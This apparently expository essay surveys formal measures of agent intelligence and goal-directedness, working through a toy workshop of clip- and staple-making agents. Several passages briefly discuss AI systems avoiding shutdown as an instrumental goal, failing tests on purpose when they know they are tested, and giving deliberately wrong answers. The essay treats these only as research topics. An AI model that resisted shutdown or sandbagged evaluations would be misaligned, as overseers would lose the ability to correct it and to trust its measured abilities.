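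Attempts to include utility while still measuring in bits have had more trouble. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* considers setting the worst outcome's utility to zero and calculating what share of the default expected utility comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. For the clip-maker, that share is 4/37, or 3.21 bits. But adding an outcome that never happens and would be as bad as losing 1,000 clips raises the score to almost 6 bits. The post also examines a method by John Wentworth that converts utilities into probabilities, and finds that each extra unit of utility adds one bit. Doubling all the utilities would therefore double the difference between two actions' scores, even though the agent's preferences would be the same.

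Scott Garrabrant suggested finding the smallest change to the default probabilities that would give an expected utility at least as high as the agent's. This measure accounts for how much better one outcome is than another and doesn't depend on the units of utility, but it still requires a default.

### Power per unit of resource

Hanson also objected that wealth and power let people achieve improbable goals. Yudkowsky defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", rather than as optimization power alone. An efficient agent achieves a lot with few resources, such as time, material or computation. Without the efficiency requirement, natural selection would seem very intelligent, since it has produced butterflies and people. He argues that human engineers given 3.85 billion years and as many experiments would do overwhelmingly better.

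Improbable results can also be easy to find. A commenter on *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* compares two tasks that each require 10 million binary digits. In the first, all the digits must be the same. In the second, they must form a music file of a nice-sounding song. Only two answers solve the first task, so it is worth 9,999,999 bits. Many more answers solve the second, so it is worth fewer bits, even though composing a song is much harder than writing the few lines of code that would solve the first. Yudkowsky replies that the first task would be harder for someone who could only submit random answers and hear whether they were right. It seems trivial to us because we immediately think of the short program.

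He first suggested measuring efficiency by dividing optimization power by the resources used. In the workshop, a planner that checks all 64 plans gets 6 bits, or 0.09 bits per plan checked. A planner that realizes its first two moves should be to charge has to compare only the four possible last moves, so it gets 1.5 bits per plan. The measure correctly favours the better method here. But if the blunderer carried out the first plan it considered, it would get 1.19 bits per plan, far more than the planner that checks all 64 and always finds the best one.

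Yudkowsky concedes that dividing bits by the resources used is "handwaving". If one mind gets 40 bits from a trillion calculations and another gets 80 bits from two trillion, the ratios are equal, but he thinks the second mind is probably better designed because its target is about a trillion times smaller. Hanson proposed studying how output changes with each input, as economists do for factories. Yudkowsky answered that someone must still value the inputs and outputs, and that using market prices only leaves this to the people who set them.

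He suggests that we might have to settle for a partial ordering, in which one agent ranks above another if it does better with the same resources. By this rule, the planner that compares four plans ranks above the one that checks all 64, because it can succeed just as well with less work. The blunderer and the planner that checks all 64 can't be ranked against each other, because the planner does better but uses more resources.

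"Cross-domain" means the agent can succeed at many kinds of problem. A bee builds hives and a beaver builds dams, but a person who watches them can learn to do both. Yudkowsky gives no formula for combining the results from different domains. He also accepts that nobody can calculate exact optimization power for most real problems, and regards it as an ideal for practical methods to approximate.

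## Measuring intelligence when the goal is unknown

To calculate an agent's optimization power, an examiner needs to know what the agent prefers. The examiner can't infer this from behaviour alone, because every policy is perfect for the goal of doing exactly what it does, and even the blunderer would score the full 6 bits on that goal.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that more observation of an agent isn't enough to identify its goal. The paper splits a policy π into a reward function R, which describes what the agent wants, and a planner p, which turns R into actions and contains all the agent's skill and biases. An observer sees only the result, p(R) = π. The first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof takes one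 line, because a planner could produce π whatever reward function it was given. An observer who knew what the agent would do in every situation therefore still couldn't rule out any reward function.

Here are four explanations of the clip-maker that fit its behaviour equally well:

| What it wants | How it plans |
|---|---|
| As many clips as possible | Picks the best plan |
| As few clips as possible | Picks the worst plan |
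| To charge, charge and make clips | Takes whichever move pleases it most at once |
| Nothing | Makes the same three moves whatever it wants |

We would like to reject the odd ones for being too complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann show that description complexity doesn't do this:

1. Any explanation of a policy contains the policy, since running the planner on the reward function produces it. The simplest explanation therefore can't be much shorter than the policy itself.
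2. Given the policy, a few extra lines of code turn it into an explanation like the third or fourth in the table.
3. These explanations are therefore at most slightly longer than the simplest one.

The second explanation is only two minus signs longer than the first. The argument assumes a programming language in which such small changes add little to a program's length, as is true of most ordinary languages.

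Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, less formally, that the explanations of behavior people would accept are longer than the degenerate ones, because a full account of someone's wants and biases would have to include the detailed patterns in their mistakes. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about what agents are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational, which the observer can't learn from observation. People must share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about who is being irrational.

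Different combinations of goal and planning can produce the same behaviour, which is less of a problem for measuring ability than for inferring goals. A machine that aims to make clips and plans well makes four clips, and so does one that aims to avoid clips but chooses the worst plan for its aim. A machine that appears to blunder is a harder case, because it may have aimed to make staples and planned badly, or aimed to carry out exactly that plan and done so perfectly. To score it, the examiner has to decide how much an odd goal should count against an explanation.

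### Kosoy's goal-directed intelligence

Vanessa Kosoy's answer is to subtract the complexity of the goal from the score. In her definition, a policy π has goal-directed intelligence of at least g if there is some utility function U, and some set of starting beliefs about the environment, ζ, such that every policy π′ that does at least as well as π satisfies:

C(π′) ≥ C(U) + D(ζ) + g

C stands for complexity, and "at least as well" means that the expected utility of π′, calculated with U and ζ, is at least as high. D(ζ) is the complexity of the beliefs, measured by how far they depart from a standard prior that favours simple environments.

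An agent therefore scores highly if we can describe briefly what it wants and believes, but no simple policy could do as well. A strong chess player scores highly because the rules of chess fit on a page, but a program that plays like a champion has to be long or do a lot of calculation.

A policy π gets no credit for intelligence from a contrived goal. Since π is itself one of the policies that do at least as well as π, the required complexity, C(U) + D(ζ) + g, can't exceed C(π). A utility function that rewards only doing what π does has to contain a copy of π, so C(U) is about as large as C(π), and g is about 0. Contrived beliefs fail for the same reason. An agent might behave as it does because it believes anything else leads to hell, as AIXI does on Leike and Hutter's biased machines, but those beliefs would also have to contain the policy.

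A program that searches every possibility for the best way to achieve U plays perfectly, and it is hardly longer than U. If C counted only the length of the program, and the beliefs were simple enough to compute with, no policy would be much more complex than its goal and beliefs. Kosoy therefore also counts time and memory, both when the policy runs and when a program prepares it beforehand. She takes the logarithm of the times, so searching through 2ⁿ possibilities adds about as much to C as writing n extra bits into the program.

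Kosoy later realized that the definition also works with description complexity alone. Her standard prior covers every computable environment and no program can compute it exactly, so the short description of a perfect player isn't a program anyone could run. In this version, a policy has infinite goal-directed intelligence if no computable policy can match its expected utility, and Kosoy calls such a policy perfectly goal-directed.

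She notes that once U and ζ are fixed, g is essentially Yudkowsky's optimization power, with policies in place of outcomes and more weight on simpler policies. She extends his measure by letting the examiner search for the goal, with a penalty for complicated goals.

Kosoy claims that changing the universal machine changes g by at most a constant, whereas the same change can reverse the order of agents on Legg and Hutter's measure. This is an advantage for systems with very large scores, but the constant could still reverse the order of two agents with similar scores. She thinks one could prove that high scores are rare among policies produced by any fixed random process. She also thinks that an agent that is perfectly goal-directed when the penalty for computation is low remains so when the penalty is high. One could then rank agents by the lowest penalty at which they are perfectly goal-directed.

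Kosoy's boldest conjecture is that highly intelligent agents have well-defined goals. It implies that if two explanations both gave a policy a high enough score, acting optimally on one would be nearly optimal by the other. This would limit the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann describe. Kosoy later wrote that her formal statement of it was probably false, but that another version might work.

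A commenter objected that even if the conjecture held, two different utility functions could have the same best policy. In the workshop, an agent that cares only about clips would make four clips, and so would one that values a staple at half a clip. Kosoy replied that the aim is to find behaviour that serves U, not necessarily to identify U. Her reply works as long as the choices stay the same, but if the workshop offered one clip or three staples, the first agent would take the clip and the second would take the staples.

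Another commenter doubted that the measure could ever give a high score. For any policy, one can write a reward function that rewards only following that policy. Its program is just the policy's program plus a short wrapper. Any shorter program for the reward function would also give a shorter program for the policy, so the policy could never be much more complex than the reward function. Kosoy agreed that this is true of the contrived reward function and said that is why her measure excludes it. Other reward functions can be much simpler than the policies that do well by them.

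### A counting version for the workshop

The workshop is too small for Kosoy's actual measure. The overhead of almost any programming language would swamp the 6 bits that it takes to pick out a plan. A simplified counting version keeps her main idea by turning Yudkowsky's rule for attributing goals into a score:

score = optimization power − bits needed to name the goal

The examiner uses whichever goal gives the highest score, and raises a negative score to 0. As before, naming clips, staples or energy left as the goal takes 2 bits. The remaining two-bit codeword means "one particular plan" and is followed by 6 bits that identify the plan, so a goal made for one plan takes 8 bits.

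| Agent | Best simple goal | Optimization power | Cost of the goal | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clip-maker | Clips | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Staple-maker | Staples | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Hoarder | Energy left | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Blunderer | Staples | 1.19 | 2 | 0 |

Claiming that the blunderer wanted its exact plan still gives it a negative score, 6 − 8 = −2. The other three agents tie, and the examiner didn't have to know beforehand what any of them wanted. The staples test failed to produce this ranking.

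Counting the bits needed to name a goal also limits how well a plan can score by luck. A random plan has at most a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of scoring n bits more than its goal takes to name, even though the examiner chooses the goal after seeing the plan. For 4 bits the limit is 1 in 16, and only 3 of the 64 plans reach that margin.

But an agent that waits three times scores 1. It still has its unit of energy at the end, and only 8 of the 64 plans leave any, so it gets 3 bits for a goal that takes 2 bits to describe. Kosoy's measure wouldn't reward this, because a program that does nothing is about as simple as a program can be. The main difference between the two measures is that the counting version treats all plans as equally hard to produce.

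Both versions can underrate an agent whose goal is complicated. Suppose a goal takes 20 bits to describe, and the agent achieves it perfectly in a problem worth 6 bits. The agent scores 0. If it faces ten separate problems of this kind, it earns 60 bits and loses the 20 bits for describing the goal only once, so it scores 40. An examiner who suspects an unusual goal therefore needs to watch the agent solve many different problems.

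### How well a goal predicts behaviour

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that we are justified in saying a system has a goal to the extent that this helps us predict what it does. Its measure of goal-directedness is how much better we can predict a policy's actions by assuming that it pursues a utility function U, with some errors, than by assuming that it acts at random.

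Their model of an agent that pursues U imperfectly has one adjustable number, β. For a single decision, the model chooses action a with probability:

π_β(a) = exp(β · U(a)) / Σ exp(β · U(a′))

The sum covers all the available actions. If β is 0, the model chooses at random. As β rises, it favours better actions more strongly, and with a negative β it favours worse ones. Among all policies with a given expected utility, this one is the most random, so it assumes as little as possible about the agent beyond how well it does. The measure is called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG, because entropy is a measure of randomness:

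MEG(π) = max over β of E[ Σ ( log π_β(a) − log(1/n) ) ]

Here the sum runs over the agent's decisions, a is the action it takes, and n is the number of options. In one example, a mouse can go left or right, and goes towards a piece of cheese 80% of the time. Its MEG is 0.19 using natural logarithms, or about 0.28 bits. A mouse that always went towards the cheese would have a MEG of 0.69, or 1 bit.

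For problems with several decisions, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Start with some value of β and work backwards from the last decision to find the model's policy.
2. Compare the utility that the real policy and the model can expect.
3. If the real policy does better, raise β, and if it does worse, lower β.
4. Repeat until the two match, then calculate how much better than chance the model predicts the real policy.

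In the workshop, we can treat a whole plan as one choice from 64. Suppose the examiner thinks the blunderer wants staples. A random agent makes 0.58 staples on average and the blunderer made 1, so the examiner raises β until the model also averages 1. The model then gives the blunderer's plan a probability of 1.75%, compared with 1.56% by chance, so the blunderer scores only 0.16 bits. For the clip-maker, the examiner can keep raising β until the model gives the clip-maker's plan a probability of almost 100%, and the score approaches 6 bits.

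| Agent | By clips | By staples | By energy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clip-maker | 6 | −0.83 | −0.19 |
| Staple-maker | −0.83 | 6 | −0.19 |
| Hoarder | −0.83 | −0.83 | 6 |
| Blunderer | −0.83 | 0.16 | −0.19 |

The minus signs mark agents that do worse than chance. MacDermott and colleagues suggest this signed version in a footnote, but their main definition drops the sign, so deliberately doing badly counts as much as deliberately doing well. Without the signs, the best of these explanations for the blunderer's behavior would be that it was avoiding clips.

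Multiplying every utility by a constant, or adding a constant to every utility, doesn't change MEG, and an agent gets 0 for a goal it can't affect. MacDermott and colleagues also prove that if an agent can affect next week only through what happens tomorrow, it will appear at least as goal-directed towards tomorrow as towards next week. The hoarder may have been saving its energy for a fourth move, but the examiner can give it 6 bits without knowing what it planned to do next.

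They tested the measure in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares in which an agent has to reach a goal without falling off a cliff, while the wind sometimes blows it upwards. The first experiment used policies that acted at random more and more often. By the environment's own reward, MEG fell from 2.4 when the share of random actions was 0.1 to almost 0 when it was 0.6 or more. (These scores are in natural logarithms, so one unit is about 1.44 bits.)

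In the second experiment, the policies were all optimal, and the goal area grew from one square to four. MEG measured with the true reward was 37.8 for one square, 21.4 for two, 16.8 for three and 18.9 for four. Easier goals mostly scored lower because more policies do well at them, so success is weaker evidence that a policy is pursuing the goal.

The drop from 37.8 for an optimal policy to 2.4 for one with a few random actions is surprisingly large. The likely reason is that the model assigns a lower probability to serious mistakes than to minor ones, but these policies were as likely to take a random action beside the cliff as anywhere else. MEG may therefore underrate a skilled agent whose mistakes don't follow the assumed pattern.

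If the examiner doesn't know U, a second algorithm searches for the goal that best predicts the behaviour by adjusting β and a neural network that represents U. In the second experiment, the resulting score stayed between 32.1 and 35.4 however large the goal area was, because the agents always headed for the nearest goal squares, and a goal that rewarded only those squares predicted their behaviour well. The search can miss the best goal. With one goal square, it found a goal that scored 34.3, although the true reward scored 37.8.

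The second algorithm also has to avoid the trivial goal. If U could reward particular actions, every deterministic policy would get the highest possible score. MacDermott and colleagues therefore let U depend only on chosen features of the world, such as the agent's position. They add that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would not be very informative, since the text is its action.

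This helps with the blunderer but isn't enough for every agent. Suppose U may be any function of what the workshop contains at the end. The goal that best explains the blunderer's behavior is then to have exactly one staple, and the blunderer scores 1.61 bits because 21 plans produce that result. But only one plan leaves exactly 1 unit of energy, so an agent that does nothing scores 6 bits, the same as the clip-maker. Penalizing complicated goals, as Kosoy does, would reduce such scores, and MacDermott and colleagues mention this as an alternative.

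### Deciding whether there is a goal at all

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) calculates the probability that a system is an agent, which has a goal, rather than a device, which just follows a rule. The method starts from even odds and, like Langosco and colleagues' test for goal misgeneralization, compares how probable the system's behaviour would be from each.

Orseau and colleagues illustrate the idea with three of Dennett's examples. Physics is the simpler explanation for a falling stone, because if we said that the stone wants to reach the ground, we would still have to explain why it follows a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when it is cold" is about as simple as "keep the room near this temperature". The network that chooses moves in the Go program AlphaGo is clearly easier to describe as an agent with the goal of winning at Go than as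 a device, which would take a huge list of numbers.

In the experiments, a triangle moved around a grid with four coloured balloons. An agent's goal could be to reach any one of the balloons, and it could make mistakes. A device reacted only to the square in front of it and its own last move, which still allowed about 10¹⁴ different rules. When the triangle ran in circles or turned whenever it met a wall, the calculation firmly classed it as a device. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the probability that it was an agent was about 99.9%.

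The triangle also once took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, although 36 would have been enough. The probability of an agent was even higher in this case, at about 99.999%, because the route, though clumsy, was long and hard to explain by a simple rule. That probability is a sensible measure of whether the triangle had a goal, but it would be a poor measure of how well the triangle pursued one.

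An agent may also change its goal partway through. In another run, the triangle abandoned one balloon and went to another. The calculation classed the triangle as an agent when it allowed for occasional changes of goal, and as a device when it didn't. An examiner who assumes that goals never change could therefore wrongly conclude that an agent has no goal.

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, look for a method that would be easier to apply to large systems. They compare how often a policy comes up in two random processes. The first picks a reward function at random and then a policy that is nearly optimal for it. The second picks a policy directly:

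G(π) = P(π | random reward function) / P(π | random policy)

A policy that is good for many reward functions gets a high ratio. The ratio depends on whether rewards are assigned to plans or to results. If every plan in the workshop had its own random reward, each would be equally likely to be the best, and G would be 1 for every agent. If the rewards are assigned to the ten possible results instead, the clip-maker gets 6.4 and the blunderer 0.3. But doing nothing also gets 6.4, because it is again the only way to produce its result. Xu and Rivera prefer sparse reward functions, which reward only a few states or transitions, as a rough substitute for simple goals.

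Nobody can list all the policies of a large system, so researchers trained a classifier to tell which process a policy came from. If the classifier gives a probability P that the policy came from a reward function, then G = P / (1 − P). They tested this on 10,000 small artificial worlds, each with ten states and four actions. The best clue was whether a policy stayed in the same state. Policies with a high G did so less often and tended to visit states from which they could reach many others.

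They then fine-tuned the language model LLaMA-2-7B on mathematics problems. Some versions learned from every token (a word or part of a word), and others from only one or ten random tokens in each text. A classifier that used the models' internal activity as input could tell these versions apart, even on a different set of problems. This result is harder to interpret because learning from one random token is a loose analogy for pursuing a distant reward, and it may not make a model more goal-directed. The classifier may have learned only to recognize a training method.

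### Whether goals depend on the observer

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) conclude in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a score shows only how well a particular model fits a system.

Some of their examples concern goals that an agent can't affect. If a mouse looks for cheese in a grid that has none, no behaviour is better than any other, and MEG is 0 for all of them. Similarly, the workshop planner that wants exactly three clips gets 0 for its actual goal. MacDermott and colleagues treat MEG as a measure of evidence, and on that reading the 0 is correct, because watching this planner gives us no evidence of how well it pursues three clips. But the 0 would be badly wrong as a measure of intelligence, because the planner gets it however well it searches.

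Rajcic and Søgaard also object that goals have no natural level of detail. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece of cheese, any cheese, or just not to be hungry. Similarly, the clip-maker may want as many clips as possible or exactly four. This ambiguity is a serious problem for predicting what the clip-maker would do in a bigger workshop, but it has little effect on the measurement of its skill here, because it gets 6 bits under either goal.

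Intelligence is harder to measure when other agents are involved. Suppose two mice are competing for a piece of cheese, and one sees the other walk away from it. The second mouse may be bluffing, or it may have a poor sense of smell. To decide which, the first mouse has to reason about the second's reasoning, which may include reasoning about the first. This quickly becomes too much to calculate. An examiner faces the same problem when a system knows it is being tested, because the system's failures may be part of a plan.

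One option would be to examine the system's internal workings. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) argues that successful behaviour is becoming a weaker sign of alignment, because appearing helpful may also be useful to a system with other goals. It also warns that evidence of deliberate scheming by AI is limited and often anecdotal. MacDermott and colleagues likewise think that understanding a network's internals could have advantages over observing its behaviour, but that this research is still at an early stage.

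Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that networks contain identifiable goals. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks on one of two tasks, then tested whether another classifier could tell from the raw weights which task each network had learned. It did no better than chance. They infer that networks can achieve the same goal in so many ways that the goal leaves no recognizable pattern in the weights. But they admit that the classifier may be at fault, and this seems more likely. Running each network on examples from both tasks would usually reveal which one it had learned, so the weights must contain the information in some form.

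Their general conclusion is partly right, and Orseau and colleagues agree that whether something is an agent depends on the observer's knowledge and assumptions. But some of this dependence shrinks with evidence. If two observers start with different weights for the possible devices, their predictions will become more similar as they watch a system. More evidence doesn't help with Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, because the rival explanations predict exactly the same behaviour.

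### Whether goal-directedness is intelligence

Suppose a thermostat decides once a minute whether to heat a room and always chooses correctly. Each decision adds 1 bit of MEG, so the thermostat scores 1,440 bits a day. A perfect chess player who chooses from 30 moves at each of 60 turns can score at most 294 bits in a game. Dividing by the number of decisions would put the chess player ahead, with 4.9 bits per decision to the thermostat's 1, but only because chess offers more options. A perfect thermostat with 100 heat settings would score 6.6 bits per decision, more than the chess player.

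MacDermott and colleagues don't claim to measure intelligence, and goal-directedness as they define it is clearly different from intelligence. The measure of goal-directedness that Everitt and colleagues used for language models is different from intelligence too. It compares a model's performance with the best that model can do, so even a simple device could score highly by always doing its best.

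Kosoy's measure handles the thermostat better. "Heat when it is cold" is a complete policy and no more complex than the goal of keeping the room warm, so the thermostat scores about 0 however long it runs. AlphaGo's network would score much higher if, as seems likely, no simple policy that needs little compute could play Go as well. Her measure therefore gives a high score for success at something difficult, whereas MEG gives one for any success that is unlikely to be an accident.

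This measure is hard to apply because an examiner has to show that no simpler policy would do as well. He can find an upper limit on a policy's complexity by writing a program for it, but he can almost never rule out a shorter program. If he fails to find a simpler policy, he may give a device that only looks clever too high a score. He also has to search through every possible goal, and may give a capable agent too low a score if he misses the right one. Xu and Rivera raise a similar objection to a later version of Kosoy's definition, which requires a search over all utility functions and universal machines. The measure is useful as a definition, but examiners can't yet use it to test a real system.

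## Measuring success at goals that serve almost any purpose

The clip-maker and the staple-maker have different goals, but both spend their first two moves charging, because energy helps make either product. An examiner could therefore score them on how well they gather energy without finding out what they would use it for.

In 2008 the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that AI systems with very different final goals would pursue many of the same means. Bostrom developed this idea into the instrumental convergence thesis. A convergent instrumental goal is one that would raise an agent's chances of success across a wide range of final goals and situations. Bostrom lists staying in operation, keeping one's final goals, thinking better, developing better technology and acquiring resources. For example, a machine can't keep counting grains of sand or making staples if somebody switches it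 off or its battery runs out. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* treats most of these goals as forms of power, since resources, information and better thinking all make an agent better able to achieve its goals.

The similarity should be greater among capable agents. According to an Arbital entry, two very strong chess programs are more likely to solve a problem in the same way than two weak ones are.

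### Taylor's definition

In 2025 Jessica Taylor proposed that an agent is intelligent to the extent that it tends to achieve convergent instrumental goals. She expects that a paperclip maximizer and a staple maximizer with the same abilities would both spread through the universe and harness the energy of stars. They would differ mainly late in the universe's life, when they used that energy to make different objects. The words "tends to" allow for bad luck, as does Legg and Hutter's average over many environments. Taylor calls the definition rough and notes that it may depend on von Neumann and Morgenstern's idea of an agent with a utility function.

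Energy is the obvious convergent instrumental goal in the workshop. We can score each agent by its peak energy, the most it holds at any time. The table also gives each agent's energy after two moves.

| Agent | Peak energy | Energy after two moves |
|---|---|---|
| Clip-maker | 4 | 4 |
| Staple-maker | 4 | 4 |
| Hoarder | 8 | 4 |
| Blunderer | 1 | 0 |
| Random plan, on average | 1.58 | 0.56 |

Peak energy gives the two makers the same score and the blunderer a much lower one, as Taylor intended. But the hoarder gets the highest score, although it produces nothing. If the hoarder wants energy for its own sake, it has done only as well as the makers, yet its score is twice theirs. If it wanted clips but never made any, it has failed completely.

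The last move causes the trouble, because energy is a means only while there is time to use it, and there is no time left after a third charge. Measuring after two moves solves this, because the clip-maker, the staple-maker and the hoarder then tie at 4. But the examiner can choose the right moment only because he knows that everything ends after three moves. In the real world, he may not be able to tell whether an agent that is still gathering resources after ten years is preparing for something or has no use for them.

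Neither version measures whether an agent can use what it has gathered. An agent that charges twice and then waits scores 4 on both, the same as the clip-maker, even if it doesn't know how to make anything.

### How equally intelligent agents differ

The planner with a replaceable goal starts with a utility function and works out what to do. Taylor suggests studying agents in the opposite direction, because a real mind may have no utility function written in it. It isn't clear, for example, what the final goals of a mouse's brain are. Her method has four steps:

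1. Choose a type of agent, such as all the programs with a certain design.
2. Choose a measure of intelligence for them, such as how far they tend to achieve convergent instrumental goals.
3. Take a group of agents with equal scores and look for differences in what they do.
4. Ask whether something like a final goal can describe those differences.

To show what such a difference might look like, she considers agents that give each state of the world a value and always move towards the highest value they can expect. The values have to fit together:

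V(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′)

Here s is the current state, a is an action, and the sum is over the possible next states s′. The value of a state is therefore the highest expected value of any action the agent can take there.

Her example has only three states, called start, left and right. From start, the agent can go left or right, and it then stays there forever. The values of left and right can be any numbers, but the value of start must equal the larger of the two. Suppose left is worth 3 and right is worth 5, so start is worth 5 and the agent goes right. If we raise left to 7, start becomes 7 and the agent goes left, just as competently as before. We can call the values of left and right its final goal because they are the numbers we were free to change, but nothing in the agent labels them that way.

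If we instead raised the value of start to 9 and left the others unchanged, the values would no longer be consistent. In a larger world, the agent might travel a long way to start and find nothing there worth 9. Some changes to a mind therefore alter its goal, while others make it less intelligent. This limits what Yudkowsky's little grey man can show. He can reverse any decision a machine makes, but the resulting machine may waste its effort, for example by digging a ditch and filling it in again. Taylor adds that the free numbers are harder to identify when states form loops or endless chains.

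The method gives mixed results in the workshop. Five plans have a peak energy of 4. Two are the plans of the clip-maker and the staple-maker, which make different products, and that looks like a difference in goals. The other three charge twice, wait once and make nothing, and differ only in when they wait. An agent with one of these plans may want exactly 4 units of energy, or it may be careless. Another 43 plans have a peak of 1, and many of them differ only in moves that have no effect, such as trying to make clips without energy. Equal scores therefore don't guarantee that the remaining differences are about goals.

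### POWER, empowerment and causal entropic forces

Energy is only one kind of means, and some researchers have looked for a formula that covers them all. In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues defined the POWER of a state s as roughly the value an agent could achieve from there, averaged over many possible goals. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* gives their formula as:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) · E[V*(s) − R(s)]

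R is a reward function, and E averages over the reward functions the agent might have. V*(s) is the total reward the best policy would collect from s onwards, with later rewards counting for less. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much less. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for being in s now, because power concerns the future. The fraction at the front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

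Turner and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that can enter a room on the left, enter a room on the right, or shut down permanently. The right-hand room offers the most ways to move around, and shutting down offers none. They prove that a state with more options has at least as much POWER as one with fewer, under most ways of shuffling rewards among the states. Entering either room is therefore usually better than shutting down.

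Empowerment, which Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced in 2005, needs no rewards at all. It measures how much an agent's actions can determine what it later observes:

empowerment(s) = max over p(a) of I(A; S′)

A is a series of actions, S′ is what the agent observes afterwards, and p(a) is the probability of choosing each series. I is mutual information, the number of bits the observation reveals about the actions. The formula uses whichever probabilities make this number largest. If each series of actions always leads to the same observation, the maximum is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different observations the agent can bring about.

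We can try both ideas on the workshop's ten possible results. For a simplified version of POWER, we give each result a random value between 0 and 1 and find the average value of the best result still available. With n results available, this average is n / (n + 1).

| Situation | Results still possible | Average best value | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10 | 0.91 | 3.32 bits |
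| After one charge | 7 | 0.88 | 2.81 bits |
| After one wait | 7 | 0.88 | 2.81 bits |
| After two charges | 4 | 0.80 | 2 bits |
| After two waits | 4 | 0.80 | 2 bits |
| After making anything | 1 | 0.50 | 0 bits |

Both measures show that spending the energy early closes off options. Surprisingly, neither ranks charging above waiting. An agent that charges first can still make 4 clips or 4 staples or end with 8 units of energy, but it can no longer make just 1 clip or 1 staple or end with 1 unit. Waiting first keeps those three small results possible but rules out the three large ones. Charging would be better if the agent could throw away half its energy whenever it liked, down to a minimum of 1 unit. All ten results would then still be possible after a charge, but only seven after a wait.

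Alexander Wissner-Gross and Cameron Freer took a similar idea from physics in 2013. They imagined a force that pushes a system towards states with more possible futures:

F(X) = T · ∇S(X, τ)

S(X, τ) is the entropy of the paths the system could follow from state X over the next time interval τ. It is higher when there are many different paths and none is much more likely than the others. The symbol ∇ gives the direction in which S rises fastest, and T sets the strength of the force. In one simulation, this force made a cart swing a hanging pole upright and balance it, although nobody had specified that goal. An upright pole can easily move in many ways, so it has more possible futures than a hanging one.

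In the workshop, the same rule would keep an agent from making anything on its first two moves. If later moves are random, the possible paths have 3 bits of entropy after the agent charges or waits, and 0 bits after it makes clips.

These formulas don't directly measure an agent's intelligence. POWER and empowerment rate a situation and assume the agent will make the best use of it. A foolish heir to a fortune therefore has as much POWER as a wise one in the same position. The entropy of future paths also rates a situation, while the force is a rule for how a system moves. To rate an agent, an examiner would have to compare the situations it tends to reach with those a random agent would reach from the same start. Taylor's definition is closer to this because it concerns what an agent tends to achieve.

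A reader of her proposal suggested rating the agent itself by adding the bits it can predict to the bits it steers, then subtracting penalties for its memory and for what it fails to predict. The bits it steers are the mutual information between the actions it actually takes and what happens next. Oddly, if we treat a whole plan as one action, the clip-maker steers 0 bits because its action never varies, while an agent that picks one of the 64 plans at random steers about 2.5.

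### Goals that lower or raise the score

Taylor accepts that under her definition some goals make an agent less intelligent. An impatient agent, for example, won't build up energy. Suppose an agent in the workshop values a clip only 40% as much for each move it has to wait. One clip on the first move is worth 1, two on the second are worth 0.8, and four on the third are worth 0.64, so it will make a single clip immediately. This is the best plan for its goal, but the agent's peak energy is 1, the same as the blunderer's.

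More patience usually raises the score, but Taylor thinks an agent can be too patient. Such an agent might put too much effort into unlikely schemes to avert the heat death of the universe.

An agent that wants to stop existing as soon as possible will score almost nothing, however cleverly it pursues that goal. The same problem can arise with harmless goals. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), Gallow describes a superintelligent agent that only wants to bring someone a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible. Stopping to improve its own mind or gather resources would delay the milk.

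Goals that make an agent especially intelligent are harder to find. Taylor imagines agents that believe in Newtonian physics and want to arrange matter in certain patterns. Unknown to them, some of these patterns are working quantum computers. Agents that happen to want those patterns will gain much more power than the others, without being any better at planning. In a more ordinary case, an agent that likes building varied and interesting things is more likely to discover new physics by accident. Taylor guesses that goals that make an agent especially intelligent tend to involve valuing whatever increases the intelligence in the universe, which Nick Land calls intelligence optimization.

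An impatient agent will probably have less effect on the world than a patient one, so a low score is a fair prediction of its influence but a poor estimate of its skill. If a developer made the agent more patient, it might become much more powerful without learning anything new.

The definition is also of little use for tasks with only one step. A commenter objected that we should prove that intelligent agents pursue convergent instrumental goals, rather than define intelligence by those goals. The goals matter in games where the situation after a move is similar enough to the one before it that the agent can move again, but an agent can also play games that end after a single move. If the workshop allowed only one move, an agent that wanted clips should use it to make a clip, but measuring peak energy would favor charging instead.

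Taylor replied that tasks with many steps are more important, since inventing a new technology takes more than one step. She said an examiner could measure accuracy on a single question, but a system that gave wrong answers on purpose would look unintelligent by that measure. She suggested that if a system can be intelligent but misaligned when answering a single question, there may be a suitable measure for that case too. She didn't say what it would be, so her proposal doesn't yet cover ordinary written exams.

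### Whether most goals call for the same means

Taylor's proposal works only if skilled agents usually gather energy, information and other widely useful resources. Gallow doubts they would. He points out that an agent may have no good reason to pursue something that would be useful to have. Being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because he doesn't value the wealth more than the time it would take.

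To test the thesis, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia whose desires are random. How much she likes each way the world could turn out is independent of how much she likes the others. He proves that in any single decision, she is just as likely to prefer option A to option B as the reverse, even if A is acquiring resources and B is dancing.

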